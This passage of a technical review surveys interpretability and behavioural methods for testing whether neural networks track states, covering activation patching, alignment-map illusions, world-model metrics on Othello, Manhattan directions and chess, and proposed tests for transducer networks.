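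From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing the board still worked in a separate test on 1,000 endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors. A successful edit shows that a network uses a state, but the network may also have another way to reach the same answer.

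### Following the first symbol through the layers

Swaps can also show when information moves from one position to another. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* uses them for this on language models fine-tuned to follow permutations of three or five objects. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a Transformer with 160 million parameters. The models were trained on a million sequences of 100 permutations each and had to give the arrangement after every permutation, so unlike in SIP, they received the states as training labels.

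Each test uses a clean sequence and a corrupted copy with a different first permutation. The model runs on the corrupted copy, but in one layer the researchers replace the vectors for the first k positions with those from the clean run. They measure how far this restores the clean answer:

(LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)),

where LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

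The required k depends on the algorithm. Suppose a network combines eight symbols in a tree. After the first round, the last position can still get the information it needs about the first symbol from position 2, so k = 2 is enough. After the second round, it gets this information from position 4, so k must be 4. After the third, the last position has the whole result, so k must be 8. If the network processed one symbol per layer, k would be 2, 3 and 4 after the first three layers. In a constant-depth algorithm, k would jump to the full sequence length after some fixed layer.

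In some models, k roughly doubled from layer to layer, as expected for a tree. Others showed the same curve with an extra band in the middle layers, where patching restored part of the answer but left it with the wrong parity. (The parity of a permutation is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps.) These models seem to use the mixed algorithm, which computes parity first. By the middle layers, the last position would already contain the corrupted parity, so patching earlier positions couldn't correct it. Consistent with this, the band vanished when the clean and corrupted sequences had the same parity.

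Other evidence supported these results. Every model with tree-like patching results also had tree-like probing results. In a parity model for three objects, the clearest "parity head" attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of sequence lengths, compared with at most 3% in a tree model. The study found no sign of step-by-step simulation. The order of the training data could be enough to determine which method a model learned, and training a model to predict parity first reliably produced the parity method.

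These swaps show where information about the first symbol goes, but not what form it takes. After the second round, position 4 might contain the state after four symbols or the combined function of those symbols, and a patch would restore the answer in either case. Telling them apart would require swapping a more specific part of the vector, such as the three entries of the function in the a and b machine.

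### Switching off attention heads after fine-tuning

Lindemann, Koller and Titov did test for reuse by intervention in a later model, STEP, which they describe in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*. STEP takes as input a sentence and a list of rules, each of which assigns an operation to a grammatical relation. One rule might swap an object with the words before it. The network doesn't receive the sentence's syntax tree, so it has to identify "cat" as the object in "Mary saw a cat" and then look up the rule for objects.

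They looked for attention heads that do this. For each head and relation, they took the cases where a word had that relation, the list had a rule for it, and the head put at least half of its attention from the word on a single position. They counted the head as a look-up head for the relation if that position was the right rule in more than 70% of these cases. They found seven look-up heads for adjectives that modify a noun.

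They then masked the look-up heads, which means they stopped these heads from attending to the list of rules. In the pre-trained network, this lowered accuracy for many relations. Masking the same number of random heads, or of look-up heads for other relations, had very little effect. For a few relations, including punctuation, masking made no difference, so the computation for these relations may be spread over more of the network.

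To test for reuse, they created ten new tasks with five rules each. As in SIP, they replaced the list of rules with a tunable prefix and fine-tuned all the weights on examples. They then masked look-up heads they had identified before fine-tuning. Masking the heads for the relations in the task lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, while masking random look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The frozen probe also tested a hypothesis fixed before fine-tuning, but this experiment added an intervention, which showed that the identified heads still mattered afterwards.

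The prefix also remained readable. For each of its vectors, they found the rule with the most similar vector in the pre-trained model. The rules they recovered this way matched the true ones with an average F-score of about 77 out of 100, which is lowered by both missing and wrong rules. In SIP, they compared prefixes with descriptions only when the rest of the network stayed fixed. Here the other weights changed too, and the prefix still contained much of the description.

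Realistic tasks have no true list of rules, so on these tasks they masked every look-up head and compared the damage with that from masking equally many random heads. Masking the look-up heads did more damage than masking random ones when the task was turning active sentences into passive ones or emphasising an adjective, but not when it was emphasising a verb. The benefits of pre-training followed the same pattern. With 100 examples, STEP got 57.9% of the passive sentences exactly right and the original T5 network 40.2%, but on verb emphasis they scored 3.4% and 3.5%.

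Masking these heads gives better evidence of reuse than SIP has, though of a different kind. Masking removes information instead of replacing it, so it shows that the fine-tuned network needs these heads, but not that it gets a particular rule from them. One could test this by making a head attend to the rule for subjects when the network reads an object, and checking whether the network then applies that rule to the object. The analysis also covers only the encoder, and Lindemann and colleagues say it is much less clear how the decoder carries out the rules.

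### An alignment for any algorithm

Distributed alignment search trains an alignment so that swaps succeed, so a flexible enough alignment could make them succeed on its own, just as a powerful probe can compute a property that the network does not. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the alignment may use any one-to-one map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that different inputs have different vectors in every layer, and that every layer has vectors that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

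Suppose a network's vectors record only the input string. An alignment map could give the vector for 0001 the coordinates (q0, 0001) and the vector for 2001 the coordinates (q1, 2001). Swapping the first coordinate produces (q1, 0001), which belongs to no real string. The map can therefore assign this pair to any vector, including one from which the network outputs 001. The swap then gives the predicted output even though the network's vectors don't encode the state separately from the string.

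Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to" with the right name. Language models with random weights cannot do this task, yet non-linear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on them. On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps exceeded 80% for an untrained network. Linear maps were more informative, because their accuracy on the sentence task rose roughly in line with the model's own performance during training.

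Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They say that if all maps are allowed, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. Unlike a lookup table, a map that fits how the network works has a chance of doing so. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

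### Swaps that join unrelated directions

Restricting the alignment to linear maps does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a network for the leading-zeros task has three numbers in its vector at some position:

- u is −1 in q0 and 1 in q1, but nothing reads it.
- w is also −1 in q0 and 1 in q1, and the decoder reads it.
- v is 0 on every real string, but the decoder would react to it.

The decoder copies a 0 if w + 3v is positive. Suppose we replace the component of a base in q0 along the diagonal between u and v with that of a source in q1. The base's values (u, v) change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises the decoder's sum from −1 to 2, so it copies the 0. We would wrongly conclude that the network stores its state along this diagonal. Swapping u or v alone has no effect, since the sum doesn't include u and v is 0 in both strings.

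Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2024. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend it to pairs of directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. They prove that if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, a linear map can join them so that every swap succeeds. In Pythia-1b, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, even though verb number in English doesn't depend on gender.

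Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a network might compute whether there is a carry and use it to raise the tens digit. If so, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but they could using a slightly more flexible linear map. They then moved the activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the network's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. The network hardly seems to need these directions for addition, although other parts of it may have made up for the loss.

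Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such cases matter. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that a swap can use directions with no effect on the output without being misleading, since a genuine representation may lie partly along them. *Parasite Features* counters that a swap becomes misleading by joining causally unrelated directions, whether or not either has an effect by itself. In the example with u, v and w, both sides could agree on testing the components separately and seeing what happens when they are removed.

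### A test for SIP's fine-tuned networks

Most of what one needs for such a test on SIP already exists. There are five tasks with known gold transducers, a network fine-tuned on each, and a frozen probe that reads most of their states. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose a base string and a position, and a source string with the same symbol at that position but a different gold state. The transducer must be able to process the rest of the base string from the new state, and its output must differ from the original one.
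2. Replace only the part of the base's vector that the frozen probe reads. The probe's answer depends on the differences between the four rows of its matrix W, which span at most three directions. If P is the projection onto these directions, the new vector is h′ = h + P(h_source − h).
3. Make this change in the encoder's top layer, which is the layer that the probe was trained on and the decoder reads. Change one position at first, then that position and all later ones, giving each the state that the transducer would be in.
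4. Let the decoder write its output and compare it with the prediction.

If the decoder reads each state separately, then for the leading-zeros machine and the string 0001, changing only the state at position 2 to q1 should give 01, and changing the states at positions 2 to 4 to q1 should give 001. In the random machines, two states rarely write the same output for a given symbol, so few pairs of states would be useless for this test.

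The test needs comparisons. Swapping between two strings in the same state should not change the output, and neither should swapping along three random directions. Swapping whole vectors would show how much the decoder relies on that position.

Because the probe is frozen, only the state relabelling remains to be chosen, and one can choose it using separate strings. This leaves almost no freedom to construct an artificial alignment, so the theorem about unrestricted maps does not apply. If the swaps succeeded, they would also meet Geiger and colleagues' requirement that an explanation still hold after further training.

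*Parasite Features* warns that a probe's direction might steer the output for unrelated reasons. One should therefore also set the three directions to their average values and check that the network makes many more mistakes than when the same is done to three random directions.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The output follows the prediction, and the comparisons leave it unchanged | The decoder uses the state, and the network stores it where it did before fine-tuning |
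| Only swaps of whole vectors produce the predicted output | The decoder uses a different part of the vector, and the probe reads a copy or only part of the state |
| No swap at a single position has an effect, but swaps at several positions do | The decoder combines information from several positions |
| The output changes but fits no prediction | The edited vectors are too unusual for the decoder, or the directions contain more than the state |
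| Swaps work in the pre-trained network but not after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning moved the state or changed how the decoder uses it |

The second result is a real possibility, since the fine-tuned network usually writes the correct output even when the decoded states contain a mistake.

The same method could help explain why the probe so often mistakes state 3 for state 1. The experiment would use positions where the gold state is 3 and the probe predicts 1, but the network writes the correct symbol. It would replace the whole vector at each of these positions with one from a position where the gold state is 1. If the output changes to what the transducer writes from state 1, the network distinguishes two kinds of vector that the probe labels the same. The probe's mistakes would then come from a misplaced boundary rather than from the network losing track of the state.

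Changing the top layer can at best establish the dependence claim. Testing the algorithm claim would require changing a lower layer and using the probe to read the later positions in the top layer. The machine with the symbols a and b is again a good choice. One could describe it to the pre-trained network and change what position 4 contains. If the network computes each state from the one before, every later state should change as the transitions require. If it uses the tree from the earlier example, a change just after the first round should affect positions 4, 6 and 8, but not 5 and 7. If it counts symbols and has already finished counting, only position 4 should change.

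One could also look for reuse directly, as Lindemann and colleagues did in STEP. The pre-trained SIP network may have heads that attend from each symbol to the transitions in the description that read that symbol. If masking these heads after fine-tuning did far more damage than masking others, the fine-tuned network would still be using the prefix to look up its transitions. This would be much stronger evidence than probing the top layer that SIP reuses the "dynamics" of state tracking, because masking tests part of the process that produces the states.

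## Testing from behaviour whether a network respects the states

Two prefixes reach the same state of a minimal transducer if every continuation produces the same output after both, so one can test whether a network respects the states without looking at its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two measures, compression and distinction.

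### Compression and distinction

The measures apply to networks that predict a sequence one token at a time, and to automata that accept or reject sequences. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each token a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. A network has recovered the automaton if, after every prefix, it accepts exactly the continuations that the automaton accepts.

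A network that always gets the set of valid next tokens right has recovered the automaton, but one that nearly always does may have recovered almost none of it. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A network that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves were, doesn't represent the board at all, but its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

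Longer continuations expose such a network. The boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second. One can define a boundary between two prefixes in the same way, using the continuations that the network accepts. The measures compare the two boundaries:

- **Compression** uses two prefixes that reach the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the score is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 if it is not.
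- **Distinction recall** uses prefixes that reach different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the network's boundary that really is valid from the first state and invalid from the second.

The leading-zeros machine can process any input, so to apply the measures we must treat each symbol and what the machine writes for it as a single token. Of the two tokens for the symbol 0, only 0:ε is valid from q0 and only 0:0 is valid from q1. The tokens 1:1 and 2:2 are valid from both states and lead to q1, so the same continuations are valid after them whichever state the machine started in. The boundary between q0 and q1 therefore contains only 0:ε.

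Now take a network that copies a 0 only if at least one of the last two symbols was not a 0.

| Prefixes | True states | What the network does next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 12 | q1 and q1 | treats every continuation alike | compression 1 |
| 2 and 200 | q1 and q1 | copies a 0 after 2, drops it after 200 | compression 0 |
| 00 and 2 | q0 and q1 | drops a 0 after 00, copies it after 2 | distinction recall 1 |
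| 00 and 200 | q0 and q1 | drops a 0 after both | distinction recall 0 |

It averages ½ on both measures over these pairs. A network that dropped every 0 would score 1 on compression and 0 on distinction recall, so neither measure is enough alone.

Both measures depend only on a network's outputs. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe used several internal states where the minimal machine has one, but it would get a perfect compression score because those states lead to the same outputs.

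### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained Transformers on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as N or SW. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The table gives the networks' scores in percent.

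| Training routes | Valid next move | Probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| With traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three networks pass the usual tests of whether they have learned the map, but the first two usually treat two routes to the same state differently and miss most of the differences between states. The random-walk network distinguishes states almost perfectly but treats two routes to the same state differently half the time. Its compression score, which measures how often it treats such routes alike, is 100% when continuations are limited to a single move, so a next-move test would not have revealed the problem.

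Vafa, Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm to reconstruct the map implied by a network's routes. It uses real streets wherever it can and adds a false one only when a route requires it. The map it built from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes included streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would have to pass over existing streets. As a control, they took valid routes and relabelled one random move in some of them, matching the number of routes the network got wrong. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one.

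The networks also often failed to produce valid routes after detours. When random legal moves replaced just 1% of the shortest-path network's choices, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random legal moves replaced 75% of its choices, and 51% of the time when the replacements were the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability.

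However, the compression measure is strict, because a pair of prefixes fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains even one token below the threshold. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of 2.3% per continuation would bring the score down to 50%. The scores also depend on the threshold. At ε = 0.0001, the random-walk network scores 79% on compression, 100% on distinction precision and 97% on distinction recall. At 0.000001, compression rises to 99% but distinction recall falls to 11%. No threshold gives perfect scores on all three measures, but at 0.0001 this network is a good deal closer to the true map than one would conclude from the headline figures.

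### Othello games and seating puzzles

The same measures separated two Othello networks from Li, Hopkins and colleagues that had similar results on next-move tests and probes. The network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 98% and 100%. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship network produced valid games 5% of the time and the synthetic network 97%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had successfully edited the board representation in a network trained on randomly generated games, so for that kind of network, the results of probes, interventions and behavioural tests agree.

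The championship network's compression score may be a little unfair. In games between people, the opening moves carry information about the players as well as the board. Treating two openings differently can therefore help a network predict human moves, even when both lead to the same position. This does not explain the network's illegal moves after detours.

In a third test, language models solved puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the arrangement, but scored only 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The compression test required it to give matching verdicts on five further statements after two sets of statements that allow the same arrangements. If it got 16% of its verdicts wrong at random, it would score about 21%, so the low score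 shows that GPT-4 was unreliable, but not that it lacked a consistent representation of the state. (The paper's text puts every model's compression score at 40% or below, but its table gives 53% for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.)

### A good map that the network uses unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a faithful map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's vectors there and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time. Linear probes could also read the streets from the activations. Given the current vector and a move, the probes found the next intersection 89.2% of the time at intersections that were not in their training data.

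The network also uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the direction for the other one. The network then chose the right move for the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections instead.

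The network fails on compression because the directions for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its vector space, so they overlap. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal only there. The signal is weakest after 60 or more moves with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of those in normal routes but 5.4% of those in the kind of test used for the reconstructed map. This could explain why the map looked worse than one with random errors, since confusing two intersections produces more systematic mistakes than relabelling a single move.

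Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of prefixes. Both prefixes in every pair decoded to the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed on compression. The failures arose later, during the continuation. When the researchers kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 98.3% to 16.7% and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Strengthening the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the compression score from 52.4% to 69.1%. This removed only about a third of the failures, so a weak position signal may not fully explain them.

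Erasing the positions that the network had stored for earlier moves reduced its accuracy on the current intersection from about 100% to 15%, but erasing the moves themselves did not reduce it. The network therefore computes its position from earlier positions rather than from the full list of moves. It can't be processing just one move per layer, because the position is already readable at layer 18 on routes of more than 60 moves.

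The two studies differ even on how well the intersection can be decoded from the shortest-path network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues decoded it with 91% accuracy using a trained linear probe, while Beckmann and colleagues report 19% using average vectors. A trained probe can combine many clues that a simple average ignores, so the 91% is weaker evidence about this network than it first seemed.

Training also affects the results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it scored 65% on compression. A network that also learned to predict its own next vector from the current vector and the next token scored 71%. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead scored 64%, about the same as the standard Transformer. But *Toward Consistent World Models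 with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead helps on the same benchmark.

### Forcing an illegal move in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object to the arbitrary threshold and look for counterexamples instead. They call a network sound if its top prediction is legal after every valid sequence. They trained 24 chess networks, and those with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. They then had each network play an opponent that always made the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent provoked an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a standard network trained on ten million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it did so in fewer than 40% of games,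 but in 86.4% when the game began with 60 random moves.

None of the networks is sound, but this is a worst-case test. The opponent has many chances in each game, so it can succeed even if the network's mistakes are rare.

A different opponent tried to make the board decoded by the probes wrong. When it provoked an illegal move from the network trained on ten million random games, that move was legal on the decoded board in only 14.4% of cases, so most of these moves were also illegal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal effect on the predicted move. However, their probes read the last layer, where the network may already have computed its move. The Othello researchers edited earlier layers too, so the two results do not conflict.

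A similar gap appears in general language models. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models could encode new meanings defined in a prompt but had trouble using them in simple tasks.

### Fine-tuning a network to see how it extrapolates

The tests so far leave the network's weights alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead fine-tune it on small new tasks and examine how it extrapolates. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't involve a classifier that reads activations. For a machine with finitely many states, it works like this:

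1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 prefixes, each with the label of its state.
3. Record the fine-tuned network's answers on other prefixes.
4. Repeat with new labels, for 100 fine-tuned networks in all.

Let φ(x) be the true state after prefix x, and m_D(x) the answer of the network fine-tuned on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

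D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures whether prefixes in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB measures whether prefixes in different states get different answers. Different states share a label half the time by chance, so the published scores are rescaled so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For leading zeros, a network that respects the states should always give 201 and 0012 the same answer. A network that extrapolated from the last symbol would group 20 with 00, which lowers both scores because 20 is in the same state as 201 and a different state from 00.

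One test used a walker on a row of five places, and another used Othello. "Pre-trained" means trained to predict the next move.

| Network | Row: R-IB | Row: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

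The pre-trained Transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the row and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But it respected the five places less well than the LSTM did, and in Othello it scored no better than an untrained Transformer.

The Transformer seems to use the set of legal next moves instead. Among pairs of different Othello boards, its D-IB was 0.46 if the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 if they did not. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal moves also have similar directions. But Beckmann and colleagues found that this network has a detailed map as well, and that the grouping even helps the network avoid illegal moves, because mixing up two such intersections still leads to a legal move.

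### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a Transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance r. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had access to the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time.

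Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure largely to how the network received its data. The original network represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions, which it did only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network that could look back over 100 positions then encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network limited to two positions encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999.

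The network with the longer context made better long-range predictions, so accurate prediction did not require Newton's variables. This resembles the case of two algorithms that produce the same outputs from a transducer. But the evidence comes from linear probes, which show only that the force is readable. They do not test whether the network would extrapolate correctly if fine-tuned to predict the force, as the original test did.

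### Does the fine-tuning test measure the right thing?

The inductive bias probe and the question about transducers both concern what a network uses when it learns a new task from a few examples. SIP's tests of unseen combinations also check whether a fine-tuned network treats a familiar state correctly after an unfamiliar history. In SIP, however, the network must learn a new machine, while the inductive bias probe keeps the same machine and changes only what the network must output about the machine's states.

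A low score does not show that the state is absent, because fine-tuning on 100 examples may pick up an easier feature that fits the labels even if the state is linearly readable. This is especially likely in Othello, where a random label for each whole board is not a simple function of the 64 squares. A network that represented every square perfectly might therefore still give the same answer for two boards that differ by one disc. That would lower D-IB and could explain why an untrained network does so well on it.

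Results on more natural tasks support this interpretation. The pre-trained Transformer was right 95.6% of the time when fine-tuned to identify which player had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, although the untrained network had better inductive bias scores. Vafa, Chang and colleagues do find that types of network with better scores tend to transfer better, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

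The scores also depend on the fine-tuning procedure. When the Othello Transformer was fine-tuned on 10 examples, its R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, R-IB fell to 0.58 and D-IB rose to 0.85. Changing the number of training steps from 50 to 500 made hardly any difference. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the fine-tuning procedure, and comparisons between networks are meaningful only if the procedure is the same.

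A network can pass such a test by memorising, without tracking the states. In randomly sampled Othello games, two sequences almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that only recorded which moves had occurred would therefore seem to respect the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues chose openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves so that this shortcut would not work. A finite test can exclude obvious lookup tables in this way, but it cannot exclude all of them.

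### Why probes and behaviour can disagree

A probe's accuracy is an average over positions, while a behavioural test may require a whole sequence to be right. Suppose a network's state is correct at 99% of positions and the errors are independent. Over a continuation of 85 moves, about the median length in Beckmann and colleagues' longest tests, the state would be correct at every position only 43% of the time. A network can therefore have high probe accuracy and poor compression without either measurement being wrong.

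Probe accuracy and compression can also concern different claims. High probe accuracy supports the claim that the state can be decoded, but compression can still fail because the network updates the state badly or because its output depends on something other than the state. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a network uses a representation of the state if its computation factors through that representation, with one function mapping the input to the state and another mapping the state to the output. If the output depended only on the decoded state, two prefixes with the same decoded state would get identical continuations. When they do not, the output must also depend on some other difference between the prefixes. In the taxi network, this difference could be the strength of the position signal or the record of earlier positions.

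A network can also behave well when a probe fails, since the probe may miss the state or the network may not need it. Even perfect compression and distinction scores can't establish the claim about the network's algorithm, because they depend only on its outputs.

### A combined test for fine-tuned transducer networks

One could apply both kinds of test to the same strings in SIP's five fine-tuned networks, using two prefixes that take the gold transducer to the same state. Both prefixes need the same continuation because the encoder's vectors for a prefix can depend on what follows it. Some prefixes should contain combinations of transitions that were missing from training, so that memorised examples don't help.

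The network then rewrites both strings, and a string counts only if the network gets the prefix's part of the output right. The rest of the two outputs should be the same. Meanwhile, the frozen probe reads the state at the end of each prefix and after every symbol of the continuation.

| Remaining outputs | Decoded states | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The network treats the prefixes as one state |
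| Same | Different | The probe misreads the state, or the network has redundant states or doesn't need the decoded one |
| Different | Same at first, then different | The network loses track of the state during the continuation |
| Different | Same throughout | The output depends on something besides the decoded state |

Even the first result would not establish dependence without an activation swap. One should also compare the outputs and decoded states with the gold transducer's, because a network could make the same mistake after both prefixes.

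Testing distinction requires pairs of prefixes that reach different states, with a continuation that is valid from both. The test would be easy on the random machines, where two states usually write different outputs for the next symbol. It would be harder on the parity machine, which copies every 1 in either state, so the outputs for the continuation 1110 differ only at the final 0. A network that lost the state during the run of 1s would fail at that 0, and the probe could show at which symbol it lost the state.

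Finally, one could run the inductive bias probe on SIP before it has learned any particular machine. One would give the network a transducer's description, fine-tune it to output random labels for that machine's states, and test it on new strings. The "naive" model was trained on the same outputs without descriptions, so for a fair comparison it would need the descriptions in its input and some fine-tuning to learn to read them. If SIP were much better than the naive model at labelling new strings by state, its pre-training would have made the states usable in new tasks as well as readable by a probe.
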